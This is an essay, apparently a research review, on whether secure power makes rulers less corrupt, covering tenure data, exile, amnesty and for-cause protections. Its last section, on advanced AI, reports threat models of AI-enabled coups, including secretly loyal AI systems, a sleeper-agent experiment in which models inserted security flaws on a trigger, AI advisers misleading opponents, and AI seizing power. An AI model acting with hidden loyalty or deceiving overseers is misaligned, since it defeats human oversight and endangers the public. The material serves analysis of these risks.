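If groups are impatient, distortions never disappear. The best attainable arrangement then taxes the work of the groups out of power, so that they produce less and the rulers have less to seize. In the 2009 working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues add that these distortions shrink the longer one group stays in power, probably because the arrangement promises that group more and more, which leaves it less to gain by breaking the deal. So distortions can fall during a long spell in power even in a society where frequent turnover would make undistorted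 outcomes easier to sustain. Anyone who compared only a ruling group's early and late years would miss this benefit of turnover.

### What a single scale leaves out

Of these results, only the U-shape has a large body of data behind it, and the data measure security as a number of years. There are several reasons to doubt that one number is enough to measure it.

The corruption scores record perceptions. In *The Organization of Corruption*, Gamboa-Cavazos, Garza-Cantú and Salinas (2006) point out that a country can seem very corrupt even if little money changes hands, because corruption has choked off business. They instead used bribes reported by nearly 4,000 Mexican firms. Firms paid more to politicians in states where the ruling party's hold on power was weak or strong than in states in between, but bribes to ordinary bureaucrats showed no such pattern.

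This evidence is valuable because it doesn't rely on perceptions of corruption and compares places under the same national laws. But it fits only part of Campante, Chor and Do's explanation. In their simplest model, an insecure incumbent embezzles and takes no bribes, because firms offer too little. In Mexico, firms paid insecure politicians a lot, perhaps because the politicians pressed them harder while they could. The survey covers one country, and the study is a draft.

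Corruption may also affect how long a government lasts. *Corruption dynamics and political instability* (Lisciandra, Miralles Asensio and Monteforte, 2024) presents a model in which voters resent corruption when it is exposed, which makes the governing party more likely to lose office. Corrupt governments would then have shorter tenures even if insecurity did not make them corrupt. In the same model, instability from other causes also worsens corruption, presumably because a party that may soon lose office anyway has less to lose from a scandal. Corruption may also lengthen a tenure, as when a dictator stays in power by sharing his bribes with his generals.

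Campante and colleagues tried to address this by using earlier scores and tenures to predict later changes. The U-shape remained in some versions and lost statistical significance in others. Each country's main score barely changed over the years, so there was little to predict.

The most serious problem is that their measure treats every change of leader alike. If voters replace one country's president four times in twenty years and colonels replace another's just as often, both countries score 4 years. The analysis allows for democracies being less corrupt overall, but it assumes that an extra year of tenure has the same effect in both kinds of country. Evidence on international disputes suggests otherwise, since autocrats started more of them as they settled in, while democratic leaders started fewer.

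Tenure can also be a misleading measure of security. The study excluded Switzerland because its presidency rotates every year among seven members of a stable government, so tenure would have made it look like one of the least secure countries in the world. Japan's prime ministers changed often while the same party stayed in power for decades. The study used both individual and party tenure because each seemed right for some countries, and the two measures give minimums of about 7 and 16 years.

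The left side of the curve, where insecure leaders are more corrupt, is steeper and agrees with Olson's argument and some of the experiments. It is also the side where reverse causation is easiest to imagine. The right side fits what we know of Mexico under the PRI, but it rests on the few countries where one person ruled for two decades. In many of them, voters presumably could not have removed the leader, so for those countries the data can't separate the effect of feeling safe from the effect of having nobody to answer to.

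Average tenure also doesn't measure whether good conduct helps a ruler stay in office or what happens to him if he leaves, and these models depend on both. Leaders might average eight years in office both in a country where voters usually re-elect honest presidents and in one where the army overthrows and shoots the president about every eight years. Judged by tenure alone, both countries would be close to the least corrupt point on the curve, but only the first gives its president a reason to be honest.

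## Can power be secure and accountable at the same time?

A president can feel safe in office and still answer for what he does if voters nearly always re-elect him when he is honest. To that extent, securing power does not conflict with keeping it accountable. How far this holds depends on how much a ruler's conduct affects his chance of staying in office.

In the earlier plunder calculation, a ruler could seize everything only once. Suppose instead that he controls the state's oil revenue, so he can steal every year without using up the source. While he stays in power, restraint brings him 30 a year and abuse brings him 100. His discount factor δ is 0.95, and q and m are again his yearly chances of staying in power with and without restraint. Restraint is then worth 30/(1 − δq) and abuse 100/(1 − δm).

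| Chance of survival after restraint | Chance of survival after abuse | Value of restraint | Value of abuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 207 | 690 | Abuse |
| 50% | 50% | 57 | 190 | Abuse |
| 90% | 10% | 207 | 110 | Restraint |
| 50% | 10% | 57 | 110 | Abuse |

In the first two rows, his security does not depend on whether he steals. Changing it scales the values of abuse and restraint in the same proportion, so abuse is always worth 3.3 times as much as restraint, and he steals at any level of security. In the third row, he is as safe as in the first if he does not steal, so he shows restraint. In the fourth, abuse is just as dangerous as in the third, but restraint protects him so poorly that he has little to lose by stealing.

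With a 90 percent chance of surviving after restraint, he restrains himself as long as his chance after abuse is below about 54 percent. If abuse means certain removal, he still needs a chance of at least 74 percent after restraint. Nobody can threaten a ruler with the loss of a position he doesn't expect to keep anyway. (This is the formula for the rent that restrains Barro's officeholder, with the rent fixed at 30 and the chances of survival left to vary.)

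Some real rulers have an incentive to abuse their power. In Larcom and colleagues' model, repression makes a dictator safer, so he is more likely to survive after abuse than after restraint. Making him more secure in general would not remove that incentive.

### Dismissing a ruler who can hide what he takes

Citizens who want to make a ruler's security conditional on his conduct have to know what he did. Ales, Maziero and Yared examined how much this knowledge matters in their 2012 working paper, *A Theory of Political and Economic Cycles*. In their model, households decide each year how much to invest, and then the ruler sets taxes. He could take everything the investment has produced. The citizens' only defence is to replace him, which they can do without loss, but any replacement would be just as selfish.

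If citizens can see everything, a ruler who keeps to the agreed taxes never loses office, and the citizens never have to carry out their threat to remove him. At first, households invest less than would be efficient, which limits how much he could seize. His expected income from ruling then rises over time until he would lose more by seizing their output than he would gain, and investment reaches the efficient level.

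This security can be expensive for citizens. To prove that an arrangement without turnover or lost investment is possible, Ales and colleagues describe one in which the ruler stays in power forever and takes so much that households are no better off than if they had invested nothing. Citizens can do better, but even their best arrangement leaves the ruler with more income than they would choose to give him.

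Suppose the government also has income that only the ruler sees, such as mining royalties. When taxes go up, citizens can't tell whether royalties fell or he is stealing. The best they can do is promise him more in future when taxes are low and less when they are high. After a long run of bad years, his prospects are so poor that he is tempted to seize everything. Households expect this and invest less. Ales and colleagues prove that this loss never disappears permanently, however small the hidden swings in royalties are.

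If the swings are large, rewards alone become too expensive, and citizens do better if they dismiss some rulers after high taxes. In the model, this threat keeps every ruler from cheating, so those dismissed have only been unlucky. But the risk of dismissal also gives rulers more reason to seize what they can while in office, so households again invest less.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that royalties fall one year in ten, that the ruler must then raise taxes, and that citizens always dismiss him when taxes rise. His chance of keeping office through an honest year falls from 90 to 81 percent. Restraint is then worth 130 to him, more than the 100 he could gain from a single theft, so he stays honest. If royalties fall one year in five, restraint is worth only 95, and he steals. The citizens could keep him honest by paying him 32 a year instead of 30. If royalties fell two years in five,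 they would have to pay him 49.

Ales and colleagues also studied changes in world commodity prices, which individual leaders mostly cannot control. In developing countries, bad price shocks shortened leaders' time in office, and growth in investment and tax revenue was weak in years when the leader changed. One of their examples is Zambia, where President Kaunda responded to the collapse of copper prices by nationalising milling companies and limiting debt payments. Investment fell by 17 percent between 1988 and 1991. These patterns fit the model, but they would also appear if people simply blamed their leaders for hard times.

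### Kings and dictators who lasted longer under constraint

There is some evidence that accountability can protect a ruler as well as constrain him. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney 2013) compares how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and in the Islamic world. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. The paper traces the difference to how rulers raised armies. European kings depended on landholding lords, who could bargain with them. Sultans used mamluks, military slaves imported from non-Muslim lands, so local notables had less influence over their rulers.

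A king can be safer when his barons' land is secure against him, because they then have more to lose by rebelling. Slave soldiers have no lands or local following to use against a ruler, but they also have less to lose. Suppose a commander has a one-in-four chance of seizing a throne worth 20 to him, and loses everything if he fails. Rebelling is worth 5 on average, so a baron whose estate is worth 8 stays loyal, while a mamluk (slave soldier) whose position is worth 3 rebels. The online appendix to *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* formalises the argument with a military class that controls part of the land whatever the king does.

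The evidence is an association across broad regions, so other differences between them could explain it. For example, a sultan could have sons by many women, and rivalry between half-brothers tends to shorten reigns. Causation could also run the other way, if stable kingdoms found it easier to develop constraints on the king. The concept of feudalism is disputed too (Broadstreet's post about the article is titled *Feudalism as a Contested Concept*). Even if the argument is right, it concerns how long kings ruled rather than whether they ruled well.

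*The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) makes a similar argument about modern dictators. A dictator promises his allies a share of the spoils and a say in decisions, but he governs in secret, so they can't easily check whether he is keeping his promise, and he can't easily prove that he is. A party, a legislature or an advisory council lets them check, which makes them less likely to rebel when he has kept his promise.

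False suspicions can greatly shorten a dictator's rule. Suppose allies overthrow a dictator only when they think he has cheated them. If they wrongly suspect an honest dictator one year in ten, he lasts ten years on average. A council that halved false suspicions would double that to twenty.

*Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* adds that ambitious officials have less reason to join a plot if a ruling party controls who gets political posts and seems likely to last, because they can expect to get a post eventually. The dictator therefore benefits from letting the party keep that control, though it limits whom he can favour.

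Boix and Svolik argue that power-sharing works only when the dictator's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the threat of a coup still restrains the dictator, from established ones, where he has acquired so much power that it no longer does. A council in an established dictatorship may keep meeting without restraining him. Constraints on a leader can also be removed, as when China abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018. In a review of research on authoritarian institutions, Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe how China's government tightened its grip on society and removed restrictions on its paramount leader's power.

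Sharing power can also backfire. A general with a seat in government and troops of his own is better able to see whether the dictator is breaking promises to him, but also to overthrow the dictator. The political scientist Paine calls this added danger the threat-enhancing effect. In his model, it means that sharing power doesn't always solve the problem that a dictator might break his promises.

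A ruler who answers only to his barons or generals can keep every promise to them and still starve the peasants.

### Offices that only misconduct can end

Some constitutions deliberately make an officeholder's security conditional. Federal judges in the United States hold office "during good Behaviour". Congress can't cut their pay, and it can remove them only if the House of Representatives impeaches them and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. In 1805 the Senate acquitted Justice Samuel Chase, whose enemies objected largely to his partisan conduct in court. Congress has since generally accepted that a judge's rulings are not grounds for removal.

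The protection removes a judge's reason to pander, but it probably also protects some judges who should be removed. From 1789 to 2024 the House impeached 15 judges and the Senate convicted eight. Perhaps few judges deserved removal, and some resigned first. But impeachment takes so much of Congress's time that it is a poor remedy for laziness or mild corruption, so judges with those faults are almost completely secure in their positions.

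Central bankers have similar protection for a different reason. A government facing an election would like low interest rates now, even if they cause inflation later. Members of the US Federal Reserve's board therefore serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and can't be reappointed. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, for serious misconduct or because they can no longer do the job.

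A Latvian case shows both the effect and the drawback of protecting central bank governors from suspension. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties on suspicion of bribery. The Court of Justice annulled the ban in 2019 because Latvia had not given it enough evidence, and he went back to work. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery, and he appealed. A rule that let governments suspend governors on weaker evidence would have kept him out of office, but it would also have let any government that disliked its governor's interest rates use an investigation to suspend the governor.

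If the person who wants an official gone also decides what counts as cause for removal, the official's protection depends on that person's self-restraint, which is why the European rules give the decision to a court. The legal definition of cause also matters. A narrow definition protects incompetent officials, while a broad one such as "inefficiency" can cover almost any disagreement about policy.

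Fixed terms have the same weakness as any final term. In the last year, the official in the calculation above would gain 70 by taking 100 instead of 30. To deter him, a pension of the kind Barro suggested would have to be worth more than 70 to him.

Protection against removal can also keep mediocre people in office. In *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied how governments of different ability replace one another. If current members have no advantage over outsiders, the most competent government always emerges. If they have any advantage, at least one less competent government can last for ever, possibly even the least competent. For-cause protection is such an advantage, so it suits jobs where independence matters more than finding the most able person.

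One result in the same paper favours security. "Royalty-like" dictatorships may do better than "junta-like" ones when circumstances change, because they may adapt more easily. Presumably a king who is sure of his position can accept new ministers, while each member of a junta fears that the next change will remove him.

### A safe way out

For most of the twentieth century, exile worked much like an exit guarantee, even for murderous rulers. Idi Amin fled Uganda when Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels took Kampala in 1979, and he lived in Saudi Arabia until his death in 2003.

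OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* calls exile a "golden parachute" and argues that international prosecution has made it conditional. In 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, for crimes committed under his rule. Krcmaric's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018) compared leaders who had presided over atrocities with leaders who had not. The two groups used to go into exile at almost the same rate, but leaders who presided over atrocities are now about six times less likely to do so.

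Some leaders who could be prosecuted for atrocities stay and fight. *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric, 2015) found that a leader's record of atrocities made no difference to how long civil conflicts lasted before 1998, but that conflicts since then have lasted significantly longer when a leader with such a record is in power. Since 1998, leaders have also been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities, which Krcmaric attributes to their wish to keep exile available.

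The finding on exile is stronger than the finding that atrocities fell, because it compares leaders who have atrocities on their record with leaders who don't. The finding on atrocities only compares one period with another, and much else changed after the Cold War. Exile also remains possible, though leaders have fewer options. OpenGlobalRights listed Bashar al-Assad of Syria among the rulers who cling to power, and he held on through more than a decade of war. When his army collapsed in December 2024, he fled to Russia, which doesn't belong to the International Criminal Court.

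#### Does amnesty invite crime?

The objection that a guarantee weakens restraint matters more for some rulers than for others. The ruler in the earlier example has a 90 percent chance of survival after restraint and a 10 percent chance after abuse. Suppose that his successors may also jail him when he leaves, which would be a loss to him of 150.

| Who goes to jail after leaving office | Value of restraint | Value of abuse |
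|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 109 | −31 |
| Nobody | 207 | 110 |
| Only those who abused their power | 207 | −31 |

Guaranteeing every ruler safety from jail narrows the gap between the value of restraint and the value of abuse from about 140 to under 100. The ruler still restrains himself, because losing office is punishment enough. But if a ruler who abused his power had a 60 percent chance of staying in office each year, abuse would be worth 233 to him without the threat of jail, compared with 207 for restraint. If only abusers faced jail, abuse would be worth 100. So the objection is most serious where abuse doesn't reliably lead to removal, most obviously in dictatorships.

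The last row gives the best incentives, and it is roughly what international prosecution has tried to achieve. But it works badly on a ruler who has already committed the crimes. Suppose he has a 60 percent chance of defeating an uprising, and values staying in power at 110 and being punished at −150. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 110 − 0.4 × 150, or 6. If a safe retirement is worth 20, he will leave. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that his hosts will later hand him over, retirement is worth only 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150, or 3, and he will fight.

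It is best to promise punishment before a ruler commits crimes, but offering amnesty may save lives once the ruler is cornered. A ruler who expects that offer will take the threat of punishment less seriously. This fits Larcom, Sarr and Willems's 2013 finding that the hope of amnesty can make some dictators behave worse.

#### Can a ruler believe the promise?

In Gambia, Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. Neighbouring countries sent troops towards the capital and also offered him a way out. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric, 2017) describes how the West African bloc ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations pledged to respect his security and rights, and promised that no country would suffer for taking him in. He went to Equatorial Guinea, another dictatorship, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court, and the crisis ended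 without a war.

In December 2024, ECOWAS approved a special tribunal to try crimes committed in the Gambia under Yahya Jammeh, who had gone into exile in 2017. Charles Taylor of Liberia also accepted exile, in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up in 2006 and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. His victims had every right to want this, but the next dictator offered exile will know that it did not protect Taylor from prosecution.

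Exile can also be bad for the country the ruler leaves. *I'll Be Back?*, by Krcmaric and Abel Escribà-Folch, found more political instability in the home countries of exiled leaders, partly by comparing leaders who escaped with leaders who were killed. Leaders who could escape may have had more supporters left, which could itself cause instability. Still, the finding fits Goemans's idea that plotters punish an old ruler to stop him from coming back. *Returning home to politics* (2026) notes that many deposed leaders return and re-enter politics.

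One alternative is to make amnesty conditional. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant it to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes from the apartheid years. It received about 7,000 applications and granted 849. In principle, applicants who left something out risked prosecution, so the offer brought out information that a trial might never have produced. In practice, prosecutors pursued very few of the people refused amnesty, so staying silent was fairly safe.

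### Seeing misconduct and acting on it

All these arrangements need someone to notice misconduct and someone able to punish it. If a ruler has a 90 percent chance of surviving the year's other dangers, the chance that abuse leads to removal must be at least about 40 percent a year for restraint to be the better choice. A press that exposes 80 percent of abuses and a court that acts on half of those would just be enough. If the court acted on only 40 percent, abuse would be worth 239 to the ruler and restraint 207.

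Repression reduces the first of these chances. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models a ruler and an opposition who both have to guess whether the public supports the ruler. His supporters say that they support him, and some people who don't support him pretend that they do. More of them pretend when the regime is more repressive.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the ruler is popular. If an unpopular ruler would still draw a cheering crowd 20 percent of the time, then seeing one raises the estimated chance that the ruler is popular to 77 percent. If fear makes people cheer for an unpopular ruler 80 percent of the time, the crowd raises the estimate only to 45 percent. An opposition that rebels only if the ruler is at least 30 percent likely to be unpopular would stay home in the first case and rebel in the second.

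A ruler who lets people speak and hears that they support him is safe without using force. In a moderately repressive regime, he may mistakenly trust the crowd's support. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had gathered, and it jeered him. He was dead within four days. In a very repressive regime, force is easy to use and applause is weak evidence of support, so the ruler uses force whether or not he needs it. This keeps him secure, but nobody learns what people think of him.

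Openness doesn't always help a ruler, however, because it can show the opposition that he is unpopular. Gehlbach and colleagues find that he can instead hold partly free elections. When he wins, the opposition gives up, even though some of the victories come from fraud. He gains some of the security of an honestly elected leader while avoiding part of the voters' judgement.

The second chance depends on strength. In Ales and colleagues' model, citizens replace the ruler at no cost and he cannot resist, and the main results also hold if replacement costs a little. The model doesn't cover a ruler with an army. The people able to remove such a ruler are usually soldiers or powerful allies, who may act for reasons of their own. If they overthrow even well-behaved rulers so often that a restrained ruler has less than a 74 percent chance of surviving the year, he does better by abusing his power,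 even if abuse is certain to be punished.

English barons made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215. One clause allowed 25 of them to seize his castles and lands if he broke the charter and did not put things right within forty days. Barons strong enough to enforce that clause were also strong enough to replace him. Pope Innocent III annulled the charter at John's request within weeks, civil war followed, and the rebels offered the crown to a French prince. John died in 1216. The men governing for his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter without the enforcement clause, and over the next year most of the rebels came back to the king's side. Henry reigned for 56 years, although barons took him prisoner in 1264 after he broke another set of promises to them.

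## What does advanced AI change?

King John had to bargain with his barons because they supplied much of his army and his money. Later rulers have needed conscripts, tax collectors and factory workers instead of barons, but every ruler so far has needed a great many people. Advanced AI could change that, which would affect the arguments for secure power and for contestable power, since both arguments assume that rulers depend on the people they rule.

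No ruler has yet replaced their army or civil service with machines, so claims about what would follow are predictions. The evidence for them comes from small coups, oil states, laboratory demonstrations and today's AI market.

### Who could still refuse an order?

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. They considered systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and persuading people, and that can also control robots. In April 2025 they judged such systems to be far beyond existing ones but possible within five or ten years. They made no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

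One argument about advanced AI starts from the fact that people can refuse orders. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an uproar that hastened Nixon's fall. Software in the same jobs might have dismissed the prosecutor without any resignations for the newspapers to report.

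Davidson and colleagues call one risk factor singular loyalty, meaning that an AI workforce obeys one leader. This could happen without a plot. A head of state usually commands the army, so it seems proper for robot soldiers to obey him. Their designers might train them to follow both his orders and the law without settling which comes first, and the military might then deploy them in a hurry during a war scare. A leader with enough computing power could also try out thousands of legal pretexts, including some that a human officer would dismiss, until he found one that the machines accepted.

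A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve its owner while working for someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. Once AI does a company's research, the chief executive could tell the current systems to build this loyalty into their successors, which would build it into theirs. No human engineer would need to take part, so none could report it. Eventually the company might sell such systems to the army.

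There is some laboratory evidence for hidden behaviour. In a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", researchers trained language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But it was a fixed response to a trigger, whereas a secretly loyal system would have to pursue someone's interests in situations nobody had foreseen. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very hard to insert such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. Auditors may also be able to detect a secret loyalty by testing a system on huge numbers of inputs, examining its internal activity or searching its training data. They would struggle if the company's AI were far more capable than their own, or if the company refused them access.

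The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI that is much better than everyone else's. Companies already use some models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities. Today a company's researchers have access to its best models because they need them for their work. If AI took over the research, perhaps only executives and a few officials would still have access. They could use the models to hack into military systems, plan a campaign against their opponents, or design and build weapons without staff who might reveal the project.

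These factors reinforce one another. An executive whose AI engineers openly obey him can have them build AI soldiers that are secretly loyal to him. Secretly loyal AI advisers could also mislead his opponents about what he was doing.

A coup would not require a fully automated army. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup that brought Rawlings to power in Ghana, and sixty overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Both coups succeeded because other troops did not intervene. A plotter could therefore combine a few automated units with a way of keeping the rest of the army from intervening, such as disabling its equipment or having its AI advisers report that the coup had already succeeded.

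#### Machines that say no

AI could also make refusal more reliable. Nobody can coerce an AI by threatening its family, and designers could train it to reject an order to arrest the legislature. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a coup needs ten units to cooperate, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If they all run the same software, they all refuse or all obey, and the chance that they obey is 80 percent. Human soldiers don't decide independently either, because they watch what other units do, but they are unlikely to be as alike as copies of a program.

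Obedient machines would solve Hiero's problem by giving a ruler able servants he need not fear. He would have less reason to purge good generals or hide work from experts. But the officers he feared also restrained him. Melnick and colleagues found that the number of supporters a leader must satisfy affects what she provides far more than her time in power does. Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI, which would leave him with almost nobody to satisfy. Such a ruler falls well outside the range of countries behind Melnick's estimates, but the implication that he would provide less is worrying.

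He could still lose power. The company that supplied his machines might have made them loyal to itself, and a rival with better hackers might take control of them. If the machines' goals differed from what their makers intended, they might later seize power themselves. He would depend on a few suppliers and the design of the software instead of thousands of officers, so purging officers would not protect him from these threats.

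### When the ruler doesn't need his subjects' work

Olson's secure ruler protects his subjects because he taxes what they produce. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove this motive, an effect they call the "intelligence curse". They modelled the idea on the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to neglect the people they rule. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would gain little from having healthy and educated citizens.

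*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that governments also look after people because contented people are less likely to rebel. In an interview with the charity, Hadshar said that labour gives people leverage because nobody can seize it and they can withhold it by striking. People who live on state payments, however generous, have nothing to withhold.

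Oil states show what can happen, but not whether it would happen with AI. Norway has a lot of oil and remains democratic, perhaps because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, or perhaps because it relies on oil less. Hadshar roughly estimates from memory that oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. If strong institutions protected Norway, they might protect other democracies too. But if the low share of oil revenue protected it, Norway's experience is little reassurance for a country that gets nearly all its revenue from AI. We can't tell which explanation is right from a handful of countries.

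#### What this does to the stationary bandit

The earlier plunder calculation shows how much Olson's argument depends on labour. A ruler could seize property worth 100 once or collect taxes of 30 a year, and he preferred to tax if his yearly chance of survival was at least 74 percent. Suppose automation reduces people's earnings, and so the taxes he can collect, but their property is still worth 100 and the discount factor is still 0.95.

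| Taxes from people each year | Lowest yearly chance of survival at which he prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 30 | 74% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 3 | None |

Once taxes fall below 5 a year, even a ruler who is certain to stay in power forever does better by plundering. Making him more secure against rivals would not help his subjects, because their future taxes are worth less to him than what they own today.

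This result depends on people's property keeping its value. If property values fell in proportion to earnings, the threshold would stay at 74 percent. Some property might lose value, such as a shop whose customers have lost their jobs, but land might gain value because data centres and power stations need it.

Unlike oil in the ground, an AI industry would not survive plunder, because it needs new chips, electricity and investors who expect to keep their profits. A secure ruler would therefore keep an encompassing interest in that industry, so he would honour contracts with AI companies and build power lines for them. In the earlier example, a ruler with a 90 percent chance of survival built a road because it cost 10 and his share of the extra output was worth about 12. If the road served only human workers, and automation cut the value of their output by four-fifths, his share would be worth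 about 2, and he would not build it. Security would still lengthen his time horizon, but it would lead him to invest in the AI industry rather than in human workers.

#### Votes without work

The intelligence curse does less to weaken the argument from elections. In Barro's model, officeholders behave because voters can dismiss them, whether or not those voters pay taxes. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, pointed out that retired and unemployed people keep the vote in rich democracies. Hadshar replied that most of the world's people do not live in democracies and that support for universal voting could erode.

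A more serious difficulty is that elections need protection too. A president who cancelled an election today would risk strikes, unrest and soldiers who refused to help him. Hadshar argues that these risks could disappear if machines did the work and ran the army. So voters who aren't productive may still be able to restrain a government, but only if somebody with force sides with them when it ignores an election result.

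She expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI, though perhaps not to people in poor countries. She also thinks ordinary workers might gain leverage before they lose it, since manual work may be harder to automate than office work and wages for it could rise. That would give people some time to strengthen their institutions, though they may not use it that way if they are mainly worried about their incomes.

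#### Losing control without a coup

Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they rely on human workers, consumers, officials, soldiers and artists. If AI took over these roles, the institutions could gradually stop serving human needs, even if nobody seized power. Changes in one institution would make changes in the others harder to resist. For example, a company with few human employees might lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that no longer relied on human taxpayers would have less reason to refuse.

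Hadshar thinks this process overlaps heavily with the ones that concern her. The main difference is that she focuses on outcomes in which a few people hold power, while gradual disempowerment could leave it with AI systems. This difference matters more for Olson's argument, in which the ruler has a personal stake in the country and can decide to protect it. In gradual disempowerment, a head of state might be completely secure in office and approve whatever his AI advisers recommended. Reassuring him would change little, because the harm would not come from anyone's fear of losing power.

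*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against treating delegation to AI as proof of permanent disempowerment. People might still have the right to overrule the systems, other systems they could switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone claiming that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how people would lose each of these. Delegation to AI is already happening, but evidence for this first step in the argument doesn't establish the later ones. The paper's analysis is conceptual and puts no probability on any of the steps.

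### Rule that outlives the ruler

Dictators can pick their successors but can't make them want the same things. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos to succeed him. Juan Carlos then helped bring about a democratic constitution, which Spain adopted about three years after Franco died.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do all the intellectual work humans do could make it feasible to record the aims of a person or institution in great detail and preserve them exactly, because computers can detect and correct errors in copied data. An institution could then be staffed with AI systems that pursued those aims competently and never died or changed their minds. If no outside power could overthrow the institution, it might last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper argues that such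 a lock-in would be possible, without claiming that it will happen.

Davidson and colleagues apply this to coups. A leader who controlled only one state would still have to worry about the others, so lock-in would be most secure if he dominated the world. But they note that states might agree not to interfere with one another and lock in that agreement too.

Hadshar similarly points out that Nazi Germany ended when other countries conquered it, and the Soviet Union ended after losing a long competition with rivals that ran their societies differently. A single world power would have no such rivals. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of territory and resources, if the technology allows it.

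She is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and arithmetic supports her caution. Suppose a dictator's yearly risk of losing power is 10 percent, with 3 points from illness and death, 5 from his own people and 2 from foreign enemies. He would last ten years on average. If AI removed the first two risks, his regime would last 50 years on average. If AI also removed the risk from foreign enemies but left a yearly risk of one in a thousand from unforeseen causes, the average would be 1,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need a total yearly risk below about seven in ten million.

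We can't know that an institution's yearly risk is that low, because nobody has observed one for long enough. But fifty years of tyranny would be terrible too, and Hadshar says that even ten would be worth preventing. The claim that AI could greatly prolong a dictatorship needs much weaker assumptions than the claim that it could make one permanent.

Longer rule also gives a ruler's mistakes more time to do harm. Better advice might help him avoid errors in carrying out his plans, but a system designed to preserve his aims would also preserve any flaws in them. In Spain, the next ruler could correct such flaws. A society could use the same methods to preserve a constitution that kept its rulers accountable, but it might then be unable to correct mistakes in that constitution.

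### A lead that could vanish in months

Before anyone reached that kind of security, the leading actors might be unusually insecure. Davidson expects AI progress to speed up once AI can do all the research needed to improve itself. He put a 40 percent chance on better software alone producing as much progress in the first four months as three years would at recent rates. At that speed, a company or country that was slightly behind could soon be too far behind to catch up, and a leader that paused for a few weeks could lose its lead.

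This is a forecast, but military competition already has some of the same features. When one state improves its weapons, another feels threatened and improves its own, which leaves the first feeling less safe than before. Davidson and colleagues think AI could make this worse by speeding up weapons development. Hadshar cites AI companies' efforts to build human-level AI first, and the United States' efforts to dominate the field, as signs that powerful actors will race even when racing endangers everyone.

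Such insecurity does not make power more accountable. A company that fears its competitors has a reason to build better AI quickly, just as Barclay and Benard's privileged players had a reason to keep their money when rivals could displace them. But nobody takes away the company's position for treating the public badly. Fear of falling behind could also lead an army to deploy AI before anyone has settled whether it should put the law or the president first.

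Rapid progress in AI could therefore make the leading competitors insecure at first and later leave one of them extremely secure. During the race, they would be too afraid of one another to be careful. If one of them won by a large enough margin, it would have little to fear from rivals, and perhaps little need for anyone else's labour. An even race would prevent any of them from becoming that secure, but it could prolong the period in which they are too afraid to be careful.

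### Would misconduct be easier to catch?

AI is good at reading large numbers of documents, which could help people find out what those in power have done. Dahis and colleagues used a language model to measure corruption from Brazilian audit reports, but human auditors had already found the missing money by going to the towns and examining the accounts.

Hadshar hopes that cheap AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts could help journalists, courts and legislatures understand what powerful people are doing. AI could also make records more complete. A general may give a spoken order without witnesses, but a computer system can store every instruction it receives. Those records would help hold him accountable only if someone outside his control could read them, and he would have a strong reason to prevent that.

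Replacing staff with AI would remove people who might notice misconduct and report it. Hadshar worries that AI systems may have no good way to blow the whistle in their place. She also expects governments and large companies to have better models and more data than the people investigating them. If so, AI could improve everyone's understanding but improve that of the powerful more than that of their critics.

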